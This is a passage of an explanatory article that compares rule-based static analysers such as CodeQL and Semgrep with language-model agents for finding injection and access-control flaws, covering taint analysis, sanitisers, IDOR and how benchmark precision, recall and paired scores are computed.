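# Language models and rule-based static analysis in finding software vulnerabilities: sanitisation, trust boundaries and permission checks

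## How code is checked for security flaws, and how the checkers are scored

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owners did not intend, such as read another customer's records. Reviewers look for these mistakes by probing a running copy of the program or by reading its source code. Static analysis tools automate the reading by examining the code without running it and reporting places that look unsafe. Security products that do this are called static application security testing (SAST) tools. For decades they have relied on rules, which are patterns or queries that people write before the tool is used on a particular program. Large language models can also read code, and they can infer what a particular program is meant to allow.

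Two short handlers show why that matters. A handler is a function that a web application runs when a request arrives at a given address, and both of these sit behind the same login check. The pair is adapted from one that *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce its tool for finding faulty permission checks.

```python
@login_required
def search_price_list(request):
    text = request.args["text"]
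    return db.run("SELECT * FROM prices WHERE item LIKE '%" + text + "%'")

@login_required
def show_invoice(request):
    number = request.args["number"]
    return db.run("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", [number])
```

The search handler pastes the visitor's text into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If the text contains a quotation mark, the database may treat whatever follows as part of the command. This is a mistake whatever the application is for. The invoice handler avoids it by putting a question mark in place of the value and sending the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as SQL.

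The invoice handler is therefore safe from SQL injection, but it returns whichever invoice the request names. Whether that is a flaw depends on the business. If each invoice belongs to one customer, any logged-in user can read everyone's invoices by changing the number, but if invoices are shared documents, the same code is correct. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has nearly the same lookup in C#. The page in that example offers users only their own invoices, but a request can bypass the page and name any other. The documentation for Semgrep, a static analyser, gives the similar example of a webshop where /order/1337 needs an ownership check and /article/1234 does not.

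An expert can define some flaws once for a language and its libraries, but others have to be defined again for each application. SQL injection is of the first kind. It is one of the injection flaws, in which a program interprets input as part of a command, query, path or page, and a list of the functions that read requests and the functions that run queries mostly describes it. The invoice flaw is a failure of authorisation, which decides what a caller may do, as opposed to authentication, which establishes who the caller is. Duarte and colleagues write the authorisation policy as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. The login check establishes who u is, but the pairs (u, r) that belong in the relation depend on the application, so library manuals don't record them.

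Both kinds of flaw rank near the top of the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, with SQL injection second and missing authorisation fourth, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

### Rules written in advance

The simplest static analyser is a text search for a dangerous function name. A better one parses the code into a syntax tree, so that a rule can match the structure of a statement regardless of spacing or variable names. Semgrep's basic rules work this way. Dataflow analysis goes further by following values from one statement to the next. Its main security use is taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data from a source, where it enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it.

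CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, is one of the heavier tools. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, it turns a codebase into a database that holds the syntax tree, a graph of how data moves and a graph of the order in which statements can run. Analysts then query the database in a purpose-built language, and a query returns either a single location or a step-by-step path. Analysts commonly use CodeQL to search many codebases for variants of a known vulnerability.

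Data flow analysis involves approximation. Semgrep's *Data flow overview* describes the engine's shortcuts. The engine considers every route through the code, including routes that can never occur. It may lose track of a value that passes through an array or a pointer, and it ignores language constructs it does not support. According to the documentation, users should expect both false alarms and missed flaws.

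These analysers all apply rules that somebody wrote without having seen the program. People often call the tools "pattern-based", which is misleading because, taken literally, the phrase describes only text search and syntax matching. Semgrep, the tool that best fits the label, also has a taint mode, which Semgrep's *Taint analysis* describes as tracking untrusted data through a function until it reaches a sink. MITRE's catalogue uses "patterns" for connections between sources and sinks, which are dataflow paths.

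Rules can still be written to look for missing permission checks. CodeQL includes a C# query for the invoice type of flaw. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* explains that the query looks for methods that take a record's identifier from the request and contain no recognisable authorisation check. GitHub rates the query's precision as medium. It may not recognise a project's own way of checking permissions. In *False positive*, alensiljak (2024) reported dozens of suspected false alarms from this query and a related one, in a project that marked permissions with its own attribute. The reply was that general rules could hardly recognise a custom scheme, and that without a better heuristic the developer would have to dismiss the alerts by hand. Semgrep's documentation reaches a similar conclusion and recommends custom rules for each application.

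MITRE's entry nonetheless rates static analysis as highly effective against this weakness, but the rating deserves little weight. The same paragraph and rating appear in MITRE's entry for a different weakness, *CWE-501*, so the text looks like a stock description of static analysis rather than a measurement. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 disclosed access-control flaws on which Duarte and colleagues tested them.

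### What a language-model agent does

An agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps. The model requests a file, a surrounding program returns the text, and the model selects what to read next. Duarte and colleagues' agents can only read part of a file, list the files in a directory, search the code for an expression, and find out which files a given file imports. They never run the application. An agent first reads the handler it is given, then follows its calls into the services and data definitions it relies on.

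An agent working like this on the invoice handler might open the definition of an invoice, find a field for the owning account, and notice that neighbouring handlers filter by that field. It could then infer that only the owner should be able to read an invoice. This rule is an invariant, a property that the program is supposed to keep true. Nobody wrote it down, so the agent works it out from names, conventions and the surrounding code, much as a human reviewer would, and then checks whether the handler enforces it.

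Some agents run code as well as read it. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a product that looks for mismatches between what code seems intended to do and what it does. It can extract a small piece of a program, run it on generated inputs, and test a suspected flaw in an isolated environment. OpenAI chose not to start this agent from a static analyser's findings, partly because the agent might keep searching where the analyser had already looked. OpenAI also acknowledges that SAST tools are good at enforcing coding standards and at catching straightforward source-to-sink flaws at scale. Because OpenAI sells an agent and Semgrep sells an analyser, their general claims warrant more caution than the counts they report.

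An agent's output is a judgement and carries no guarantee. The agent may never open the relevant file, may infer the wrong intention from a misleading name, or may give a different answer on the next run. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that three runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same prompt on the same application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. The underlying model is now well over a year old, but Duarte and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still concede that their system cannot match the reproducibility of a static analyser, which returns the same findings each time it scans the same code. Reproducibility is useful but doesn't guarantee correctness, because a rule that doesn't cover a flaw will miss it on every run.

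### Terms for defences and permissions

A sanitiser is code that checks or changes data so that it is safe for a particular use. Code that makes text safe to display on a web page may do nothing to make it safe inside a database query. OpenAI warns against treating a call to a sanitiser as proof that the system is safe.

Sanitisers are often placed at a trust boundary. MITRE describes this as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other; validation lets data cross. GitHub's *Trust boundary violation* uses a slightly wider definition, in which a value passes from a less trusted context to a more trusted one. The wider definition is more useful because requests, as well as data, cross trust boundaries. An ordinary user's request to an administrator's function crosses one even if every character in it is harmless.

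Privilege separation means dividing a system so that each user or component can do only what its role requires. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, developed the idea for operating-system services, where a single programming error in a highly privileged service can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Their design lets parts of one application run with different levels of privilege. Web applications more often divide privileges between customers, staff and administrators.

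Data authority concerns which copy of a fact a decision may rely on. Suppose a programmer repairs the invoice handler by comparing the logged-in user with an "owner" field in the request. This check doesn't prevent unauthorised access, because callers can put their own names in that field. It must use the owner stored with the invoice instead. The tool described in *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) works out whether each value used in a check comes from the authenticated caller, the client's request, a stored record or a constant in the code.

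The unrepaired invoice handler has an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. This flaw occurs when a request names another user's record and the program does not check that the caller may use it. Yang and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding an IDOR. Before the access takes effect, the program must check that the authenticated caller has permission to perform that operation on that specific object, and it must end the request if the check fails. Permission to read a record, for example, is not enough to delete it. IDOR is one form of broken access control, which covers any failure to enforce who may do what to which resource. MITRE notes that OWASP, a body that publishes lists of web security risks, has used "IDOR" more broadly, to include requests that escape from the intended file directory.

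Numbers such as CWE-639 come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains as a common language for describing such problems. SQL injection is CWE-89 and missing authorisation is CWE-862. A weakness is a condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in any number of products, while a vulnerability is an instance in a particular product. The October 2026 edition contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026).

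### Precision, recall and false alarms

In a hypothetical test, a tool checks 1,000 functions, of which 30 are vulnerable and 970 are safe. It reports 118 functions as vulnerable, of which 21 are vulnerable and 97 are safe. Three measures describe this result.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 21 real flaws reported, out of 30 that exist | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 97 safe functions reported, out of 970 that exist | 10% |
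| Precision | 21 correct reports, out of 118 reports | 18% |

More than four in five of the tool's reports are wrong, despite a false-positive rate that sounds tolerable, because safe code vastly outnumbers vulnerable code. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) counts 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions in PrimeVul, a research collection of C and C++ code, so about 3% are vulnerable there, as in the example. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and benign functions, the same tool would have a precision of 88%. A benchmark's precision figure therefore applies to a working codebase only if the two have a similar proportion of vulnerable code.

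A tool can also score fairly well on a balanced test set by flagging everything. *AEGIS* (2026) considers a tool that labels every function vulnerable in PrimeVul's test set, which has 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. The tool would have perfect recall and 50% precision, giving it an F1 score (a common average of the two) of 0.67, even though its false-positive rate would be 100%.

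A paired test prevents a tool from scoring well by flagging everything. It presents each vulnerable piece of code with its repaired version and credits the tool only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, showed how far F1 and paired scores can diverge. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, had an F1 score of 0.67, the highest of seven models, but flagging everything would have earned the same score. It got 11% of the pairs right and flagged both versions in 82%.

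Paired scores need a baseline for random guessing. A model that flags any function with probability p, regardless of what it contains, gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which reaches 25% when p is one half. It gets pairs backwards equally often. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, so random guessing scores zero on average. The scores of 37 of the 68 models they tested could not be distinguished from zero. These models saw single functions without the surrounding code, so the result is stronger evidence about the scoring of such tests than about agents that can open other files.

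The paired test has to be narrower for whole applications. A repaired version may still contain other, undisclosed flaws, so Duarte and colleagues penalise a tool on that version only if it still reports the flaw that the repair removed.

In most research, "true positive rate" means recall, but Semgrep's 2025 experiment uses it to mean precision. Claude Code's 22% for IDOR in that experiment is 13 correct findings out of 59 reported. The 78% "false positive rate" in the same post is the share of those reports that were wrong, so it cannot be compared with a false-positive rate in the usual sense. A later comparison by Semgrep uses precision and recall in their standard senses.

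Precision can be measured on real programs, given enough labour. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings by hand, and they had to test most of the IDOR reports on running software because many looked correct at first. Recall is harder to measure because it requires the total number of flaws, which nobody knows for a large working application. Semgrep therefore did not estimate what its agents had missed. An ordinary false-positive rate can't be calculated either, because the amount of code that is truly safe is also unknown.

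Researchers get round this in two ways, and both have drawbacks. They can measure recall against flaws that maintainers have already disclosed, as Duarte and colleagues do. The result covers only flaws that earlier reviewers found, so it could overstate recall if the undisclosed ones are harder to find. Or they can build artificial applications in which they know every flaw and every safe case, as in the OWASP Benchmark. Semgrep objects that the code in such collections is often unrealistic, with comments and variable names that point to the flaws, and that language models have probably seen both the code and published write-ups of it in training.

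## How rules trace untrusted input to an injection flaw

The price-list search handler is unsafe because text from a request becomes part of a SQL command. A taint analyser finds such flaws by working out where values can travel in a program, then looking for a route from the request to the database.

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a check that a compiler could run to ensure that confidential inputs never influence public outputs. Injection reverses the concern, because the danger comes from what enters the program. Livshits and Lam (2005), in *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis*, looked for such flaws in Java web applications. They treated SQL injection, cross-site scripting (input that runs as a script in a visitor's browser), path traversal and command injection as one problem, in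 which an object derived from user input reaches a sensitive operation.

### From source code to a graph

The analyser first parses the code into a syntax tree. It then builds a data flow graph, whose nodes are the parts of the code that carry a value when the program runs. An edge between two nodes means data may pass from one to the other. In an example from GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the expression `x || y` evaluates to either x or y, so the graph has an edge from each variable to the whole expression. An if statement appears in the syntax tree but has no node in the data flow graph, because it carries no value.

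Each type of statement moves taint in a fixed way. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, define the steps for a small programming language. In simplified form they are:

| Statement | Where taint goes |
|---|---|
| `x = y` | from y to x |
| `x = y.f` | from field f of y to x |
| `x.f = y` | from y to field f of x, and to the same field under any other name the object may have |
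| calling `m(a)` | from the argument a to the matching parameter inside m |
| returning from `x = m(a)` | from the returned value to x, and from the parameter back to a if m put tainted data into it |

Writing to a field is the difficult case, because two variables may refer to the same object. In an example from Livshits and Lam, a program adds the visitor's text to the text buffer in one variable and builds its query from the buffer in another. If the analyser can't establish whether the two variables refer to the same buffer, it may raise a false alarm or miss a flaw. A separate step called pointer analysis estimates which variables can refer to the same object.

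Taint tracking also has to follow data after it changes. After `y = x + 1`, y no longer holds the value of x, so ordinary value tracking stops, but taint tracking continues because y still depends on x. Detecting SQL injection requires this extra step because inserting input into a query creates a new string.

A rule then marks some nodes as sources, some as sinks and some as sanitisers. Let E be the set of edges, and let S, T and B be the sets of sources, sinks and sanitisers. The analyser reports a flaw when the graph contains a path v₀, v₁, …, vₖ such that:

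- v₀ is in S and vₖ is in T;
- every step (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) is in E;
- no vᵢ is in B.

Equivalently, an analyser can delete every sanitiser from the graph and check whether a source can still reach a sink. CodeQL's SQL injection query for Java works this way. GitHub's *Module QueryInjectionFlowConfig* states that a barrier, CodeQL's name for a sanitiser, removes the node from the graph completely. Livshits and Lam's original definition has the same chain from source to sink but no set B. They listed the methods that pass taint on and left out sanitisers.

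The condition concerns paths in a graph, and some of those paths may never occur when the program runs. Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can decide in every case whether some run of a program produces a forbidden flow, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They therefore check whether the program's text specifies such a flow. This check always finishes, but it raises some false alarms. For example, it rejects a forbidden assignment even inside a branch that can never run because it requires x to be both zero and non-zero.

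### One rule and three search handlers

Here is a Semgrep rule for the search handler, with its name and message left out. `escape_sql` stands for a cleaning function from some library.

```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - pattern: request.args[...]
pattern-sanitizers:
  - pattern: escape_sql(...)
pattern-sinks:
  - patterns:
      - pattern: db.run($QUERY, ...)
      - focus-metavariable: $QUERY
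```

The three dots match anything. The last two lines restrict the sink to the first argument of `db.run`, which is the text of the command. The rule meets three versions of the handler:

```python
def search_unsafe(request):
    text = request.args["text"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM prices WHERE item LIKE '%" + text + "%'"
    return db.run(query)

def search_repaired(request):
    text = request.args["text"]
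    query = "SELECT * FROM prices WHERE item LIKE ?"
    return db.run(query, ["%" + text + "%"])

def tidy(text):
    return text.replace("'", "''")

def search_tidied(request):
    text = tidy(request.args["text"])
    query = "SELECT * FROM prices WHERE item LIKE '%" + text + "%'"
    return db.run(query)
```

In the unsafe version, taint passes from the request to `text`, through the joined string to `query`, and into the first argument of `db.run`. The analyser reports this path because it has no sanitiser. Semgrep includes a trace of the path with each finding. The trace shows only one path to a sink even if there are several, so a developer who fixes the reported path may see another in the next scan.

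The repaired version produces no report, although the program never cleans the visitor's text. The command is now a fixed string, and the program passes the text as the second argument, which is not a sink. The rule has to specify which argument is the sink, because a rule that marked every argument of `db.run` would flag the repair too. Livshits and Lam's sink descriptions therefore include an argument number. Their list also includes the function that prepares a parameterised statement, and GitHub does the same for Go, because a developer can still paste user input into the statement's template.

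The third version calls `tidy`, a custom function that doubles every quotation mark. The rule doesn't list `tidy` as a sanitiser, and by default Semgrep passes taint from a function's inputs to its output, so it reports the handler. Following the data into the body of `tidy` would not change the result, because the output of `replace` still derives from tainted text. The rule doesn't check whether doubling the quotation marks is enough for this query, so the report would be identical if `tidy` only removed spaces.

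An unfamiliar function can also cause the opposite error, a missed flaw. If `tidy` came from a library whose source code was unavailable, CodeQL would need a summary, a short description of how data passes through the function. Without one, CodeQL would normally stop tracing the data at the call and report nothing, even if `tidy` failed to make the input safe.

### How developers declare a sanitiser

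The maintainers of the third handler can suppress the report by adding `tidy(...)` to the rule's list of sanitisers. In CodeQL this used to require custom query code, but developers can now do it with an entry in a YAML file, a plain-text configuration format, according to GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026). The entry can declare a barrier, which is a function whose output is safe for a particular use, or a barrier guard, which is a function that checks data and returns true or false. A barrier guard stops the taint only in the branch where the function returned the accepted value.

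GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* gives this entry for a function that escapes text for the MySQL database:

```yaml
["", "", False, "mysql_real_escape_string", "", "", "Argument[*1]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The entry lists the function, the argument where the function writes the cleaned text, and the kind of flaw it prevents. The last field records that a person wrote the entry. Because each barrier applies to one kind of flaw, a function declared safe for web pages doesn't suppress a SQL injection report.

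Within one kind of flaw, however, a function either counts as a barrier or doesn't. Some cleaning functions protect certain positions in a query but not others, and the entry has no field to record which. The analyser also doesn't test whether a declared barrier makes input safe. If the maintainers list a version of `tidy` that only removes spaces, the analyser stops reporting the flaw even though it is still there.

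By default, Semgrep treats everything inside a matching sanitiser call as clean, including any sink. If a rule lists `tidy` as a sanitiser and a handler ends with `return tidy(db.run(query))` to clean the results for display, the rule would miss an unsafe query because `db.run(query)` is inside the call to `tidy`. Setting `exact: true` on the sanitiser makes Semgrep treat only the call's result as clean.

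### Syntax, single functions and whole programs

The simplest rule for SQL injection matches the shape of the code, such as a call to `db.run` whose argument joins strings with a plus sign, without tracking data flow. This rule catches the original search handler, which builds its command inside the call, but misses `search_unsafe`, which builds the same command one line earlier. It also flags commands assembled entirely from fixed strings, because the syntax doesn't show where a value came from.

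| Method | Cost | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic match | Lowest, with no data flow graph | Commands built before the call; the origin of the joined text |
| Taint within one function | Usually low enough to cover every function in a codebase | Flows through other functions and object fields |
| Taint across functions in one file | In Semgrep, close to the cost for single functions | Flows through other files |
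| Taint across files | Semgrep advises at least 4 GB of memory per processor core and recommends 8 GB or more | Flows through code or calls that the analyser cannot resolve |

Large applications often read a request in one file and run the query in another, so analysis across files matters. It is also the hardest kind of analysis to do well. GitHub advises people writing whole-program queries to narrow their sources and sinks because these queries take more time and energy to compute. Semgrep offers cross-file analysis for only some languages, and only in its paid product.

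Following calls also creates an accuracy problem. Livshits and Lam describe a small class that stores a web address and returns it on request. A program creates two objects of this class, one holding a visitor's address and the other a fixed address. An analyser that merges all calls to the class marks both results as possibly tainted. An analyser that keeps the calls separate marks only the visitor's address, but the number of call paths grows exponentially with the size of the program. Livshits and Lam used a compressed representation that could handle about 10¹⁴ calling contexts, in programs of almost 1,000 classes.

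Kishor and colleagues write that precise whole-program analyses of large applications still take hours and tens of gigabytes of memory, and that even a trivial Java program can depend on 3,000 classes. Analysers save work by summarising each function once, as a list of which inputs can reach which outputs, and reusing the summary at every call.

### Why the method suits injection

SQL injection is a flaw in any application, so one description of a database library works for every program that uses it. Livshits and Lam compiled their lists of sources and sinks from the documentation of Java's standard web interfaces and applied them to nine open-source applications. They found 29 real security errors, spread across eight of the applications, and 12 false alarms. All 12 false alarms were in one application, where the analyser tracked strings from library routines too imprecisely. They could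 not count flaws outside their lists, so their results provide little information about recall.

The procedure is also repeatable in principle, because it computes reachability in a graph and involves no sampling. However, when Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025) ran 12 popular open-source tools for *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, 8 gave results that varied between runs. Most of the causes they identified in the tools' histories were ordinary programming errors, such as mistakes in concurrent code or reliance on the order of an unordered collection. Developers can fix these errors without changing the method, as Miao and colleagues describe doing for FlowDroid, a taint analyser for Android applications.

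Rule-based scans are usually fast enough to run on each proposed change. GitHub (2026) measured CodeQL scans in more than 100,000 repositories and grouped them into those taking under three minutes, three to seven minutes, and over seven minutes. Those cut-offs suggest that scans usually take minutes, although GitHub acknowledges that full scans of large codebases can be slow.

CodeQL shortens scans through incremental analysis. It keeps a cached database for the whole codebase, builds a small one for the new or changed code, and combines the two. For the longest scans, this saved an average of 70% of the time for JavaScript and Python, 51% for Java, but only 8% for C#. GitHub (2026) later reported savings of 46% for C and C++ and 25% for Go, also for the longest scans. An earlier version of the feature did not change the reported alerts, according to GitHub's *Incremental security analysis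 makes CodeQL up to 20% faster in pull requests* (2025).

### What the method takes for granted

A path search can only find flaws that the rule's lists describe. Livshits and Lam acknowledged that even a sound analysis, one that finds every match in the code it examines, misses important errors if its specification is incomplete. To find missing sources, they modified the applications to record where the web server called into them. They also looked for tainted objects whose data seemed to go no further, and found that some had been passed to obscure methods that were missing from the lists.

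Taint analysis can miss flows even in ordinary code. In an example from Semgrep, a program adds user input to a set, takes it out again and passes it to a sink. The analyser misses this flow until someone writes a propagator, an instruction to treat the whole set as tainted once a tainted item is added. Detection also depends on which sources are enabled. CodeQL includes network data by default, but in the languages that support the setting, a team has to enable files, environment variables or database values separately.

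Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis*, separate the taint engine, which follows the data, from the taint rules, which specify what to follow. They describe writing the rules by hand as laborious and error-prone, and use a language model to identify sources and sinks in compiled programs. Kishor and colleagues use a model-based agent for the narrower task of proposing a summary of how taint passes through a function. A conventional checker then tries to prove that the summary omits no flow.

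On six large Go codebases, the agent wrote 97 summaries, and the checker proved them sound for 93% of the methods they covered. With the summaries, the analyser proved 9 of 16 security properties on which it had previously run out of time. Checking the summaries is useful because if the agent guesses wrong about a flow, its summary fails the check instead of silently hiding a flaw. The proofs hold only if the program avoids certain features, including reflection, which lets a program choose a method by name while it is running.

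Several features, including reflection and callbacks, obscure which function a call will reach. With a callback, a program passes a function to a framework, which calls it later. Web frameworks start request handlers in a similar way, so the application's own code may contain no call to them. Analysers use special models or approximations to fill these gaps in the call graph, the map of which functions can call which others. Livshits and Lam, for instance, handled only common uses of reflection.

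Call graphs for Android applications, which depend heavily on callbacks, can omit many of the methods that actually run. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) compared the call graphs from five analysers with records of methods that real applications had executed. FlowDroid built a graph for 94.6% of 1,055 applications, but in the median application, the graph contained only 41.1% of the recorded methods that a standard list classifies as sources or sinks. The medians for the five analysers ranged from 40.8% to 95.6%, on somewhat different sets of applications. An analyser can therefore finish without an error even when its graph omits much of the relevant code. However, a missing method doesn't always mean a missed vulnerability, and these figures don't carry over directly to web applications.

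Most taint analysers also leave out implicit flows, in which data influences a value without being copied into it. In Denning and Denning's example, a program sets y to 1 and then changes it to 0 if x is 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x, although no statement assigns x to y. Their check covered implicit flows because such flows can leak secrets. Kishor and colleagues' analysis ignores them, which is often the better choice for finding injection flaws. For example, a handler may let visitors sort a price list by choosing between two column names written in the code. The visitor's choice affects the query, but none of the visitor's text enters it, so a report would be a false alarm.

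## Rules and language models compared on injection flaws

In direct comparisons on injection flaws, rules have a smaller advantage over language models than expected, and its size depends on the programming language, the model and the kind of code tested. Injection should be where rules do best, because the dangerous functions are the same from one application to the next.

### The OWASP Benchmark

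ABSENTIA, the tool Duarte and colleagues built for permission checks, uses agents to examine an application one request handler at a time. To see whether it could also find injection flaws, they ran it unchanged on the Python and Java versions of the OWASP Benchmark, keeping only the injection categories, such as SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. That left 677 Python cases (240 vulnerable) and 1,572 Java cases (819 vulnerable).

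They scored each tool with Youden's J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the same as recall. A perfect tool scores 1. A tool that flags everything scores 0, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1, and a tool that guesses at random also scores 0 on average. Duarte and colleagues calculated the rates for each category and then averaged them, so that each category counts equally regardless of how many cases it has.

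Two of the competitors, CodeQL and Semgrep, are rule-based analysers. The third, IRIS, combines a language model with CodeQL, using a method that Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) first described for Java in *IRIS*. The fourth, RepoAudit, is an agent that explores code looking for data flows. ABSENTIA, IRIS and RepoAudit all used MiniMax-2.5, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights.

| Language and tool | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
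|---|---|---|---|
| Java: CodeQL | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Java: IRIS | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Java: ABSENTIA | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Java: RepoAudit | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Python: ABSENTIA | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Python: IRIS | not stated | not stated | 0.24 |
| Python: CodeQL | not stated | not stated | 0.18 |

A few of these entries are sums or differences of figures that Duarte and colleagues report, and discrepancies of 0.01 are due to rounding. Semgrep scored below ABSENTIA in both languages.

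The claim that rules do better on injection therefore holds in Java, by a modest margin and against a cheap model, but fails in Python. In Java, CodeQL and ABSENTIA both caught nearly every vulnerable case, and CodeQL led because it flagged fewer of the safe ones. Duarte and colleagues attribute CodeQL's drop in Python to its queries, which people wrote in advance for each language and which fit some languages better than others. ABSENTIA works out what to search for from the application itself, and its score differed by only 0.06 between the two languages.

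Results with a stronger model weaken the claim further. When Duarte and colleagues repeated the Python test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, ABSENTIA's false-positive rate fell from 0.42 to 0.14 and its recall rose from 0.85 to 0.95, at 6.2 times the cost. On SQL injection, neither model raised a false alarm, but Sonnet 5 found all of the flaws and the cheaper model found 60%. Even with Sonnet 5, ABSENTIA flagged 46% of the safe cases for LDAP injection, which concerns queries to a directory of users, and found only half of the flaws in which input runs as program code.

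Nobody repeated the Java test with the stronger model. ABSENTIA already had full recall there, so it would overtake CodeQL if its false-positive rate fell from 0.62 to below 0.51. That is a much smaller improvement than the one in Python, so ABSENTIA would probably overtake CodeQL in Java with the stronger model. But the rerun doesn't show that an agent beats a combination of model and analyser, because IRIS and RepoAudit stayed on the cheaper model.

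The ranking also depends on J, which gives the two rates equal weight even though most code in a real application is safe. If only 3% of the cases were vulnerable, the Java rates would give RepoAudit a precision of about 15%, IRIS 9%, CodeQL 6% and ABSENTIA 5%. Ranked by precision, RepoAudit would move from last place to first, while still missing more than three-quarters of the flaws. Duarte and colleagues consider a missed flaw the worse error, because it stays in the application, whereas a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. That is reasonable for a single careful audit but less convincing for a tool that runs on every change, because developers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

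A larger problem is that the benchmark code is artificial. CodeQL caught essentially every flaw in the Java benchmark, but Li, Dutta and Naik found that it detected only 27 of 120 disclosed flaws in real Java projects. The benchmark probably overstates how well rules work, because it uses library functions that CodeQL's lists already cover. It may also overstate how well models work, since the Java version dates from 2016 and could be in their training data.

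### Semgrep's study of working applications

Semgrep's September 2025 study used 11 actively maintained Python web applications, ranging from 2,000 to 250,000 lines of code, rather than artificial code. The researchers ran both Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini on each application, once for each of six flaw classes. The table shows how many of the 445 reports the researchers judged correct. Server-side request forgery, one of the six classes, lets a caller make the server send requests to an address the caller chooses.

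| Flaw class | Claude Code: correct reports | Codex: correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| All classes | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

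Semgrep concluded that the agents understand context but struggle to follow data through many functions and files. It reports that Claude Code lost track of data on its way from the server to the browser, mistook fixed values for user input, and overlooked sanitisation on the server. Claude Code also often recommended parameterising SQL queries that were already safe. Semgrep counted these as false alarms, although following the advice would usually be harmless. Some other suggested fixes escaped web page text twice and broke the display.

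The counts only weakly support the contrast between context and data flow. Ten of Claude Code's 13 correct IDOR reports came from a single application, where it made no false IDOR reports. In the other ten applications, 3 of 49 IDOR reports were correct, or 6%, about the same as for SQL injection. Codex showed the opposite pattern, with no correct IDOR reports and its best result on path traversal, an injection flaw. The counts show more clearly that both agents reported many more false alarms than real flaws in nearly every class.

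The study can't establish that rules would have done better, because Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, didn't publish results from running it on the same applications. The study also has no recall figures, and both models are now old. Semgrep withheld the applications' names while their maintainers fixed the flaws, so others couldn't check the counts at the time.

The prompt may have added to the false alarms. Semgrep used a simple template, changing only the name of the flaw class, and told the agent that several flaws of that class had already been reported in the application, whether or not the application contained any. This could lead an agent to keep reporting flaws until it had several. Semgrep also tried Anthropic's ready-made security review command on three of the applications. The command found one cross-site scripting flaw in total, but it is meant for reviewing a proposed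 change, and Semgrep ran it on whole codebases.

### Two studies in which models did better

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) seems to contradict Semgrep's conclusion. It compares three scanners with three models on ten C# projects containing 63 known flaws. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, while the scanners' ranged from 0.26 to 0.55.

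The largest project had about 5,300 characters of code, perhaps 150 lines, and none had more than ten files. A program pasted each entire project into a single prompt, so the models never had to decide which files to read. The flaws included SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, as well as hard-coded passwords, weak encryption and outdated libraries. The published averages combine all these classes, so they can't show how the tools compared on injection.

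The method of averaging also makes the gap look larger. Gnieciak and Szandala calculated an F1 score for each project and then took the mean. A scanner that reported nothing in a project with one flaw scored zero for that project, which counted as much as a project with 13 flaws. Adding up their counts across all ten projects gives a different picture:

| Tool | Correct reports | Precision | Recall | F1 from totals | Published average F1 |
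|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 of 15 | 87% | 21% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CodeQL | 21 of 26 | 81% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Snyk Code | 42 of 57 | 74% | 67% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 of 74 | 74% | 87% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 48 of 61 | 79% | 76% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 of 70 | 74% | 83% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

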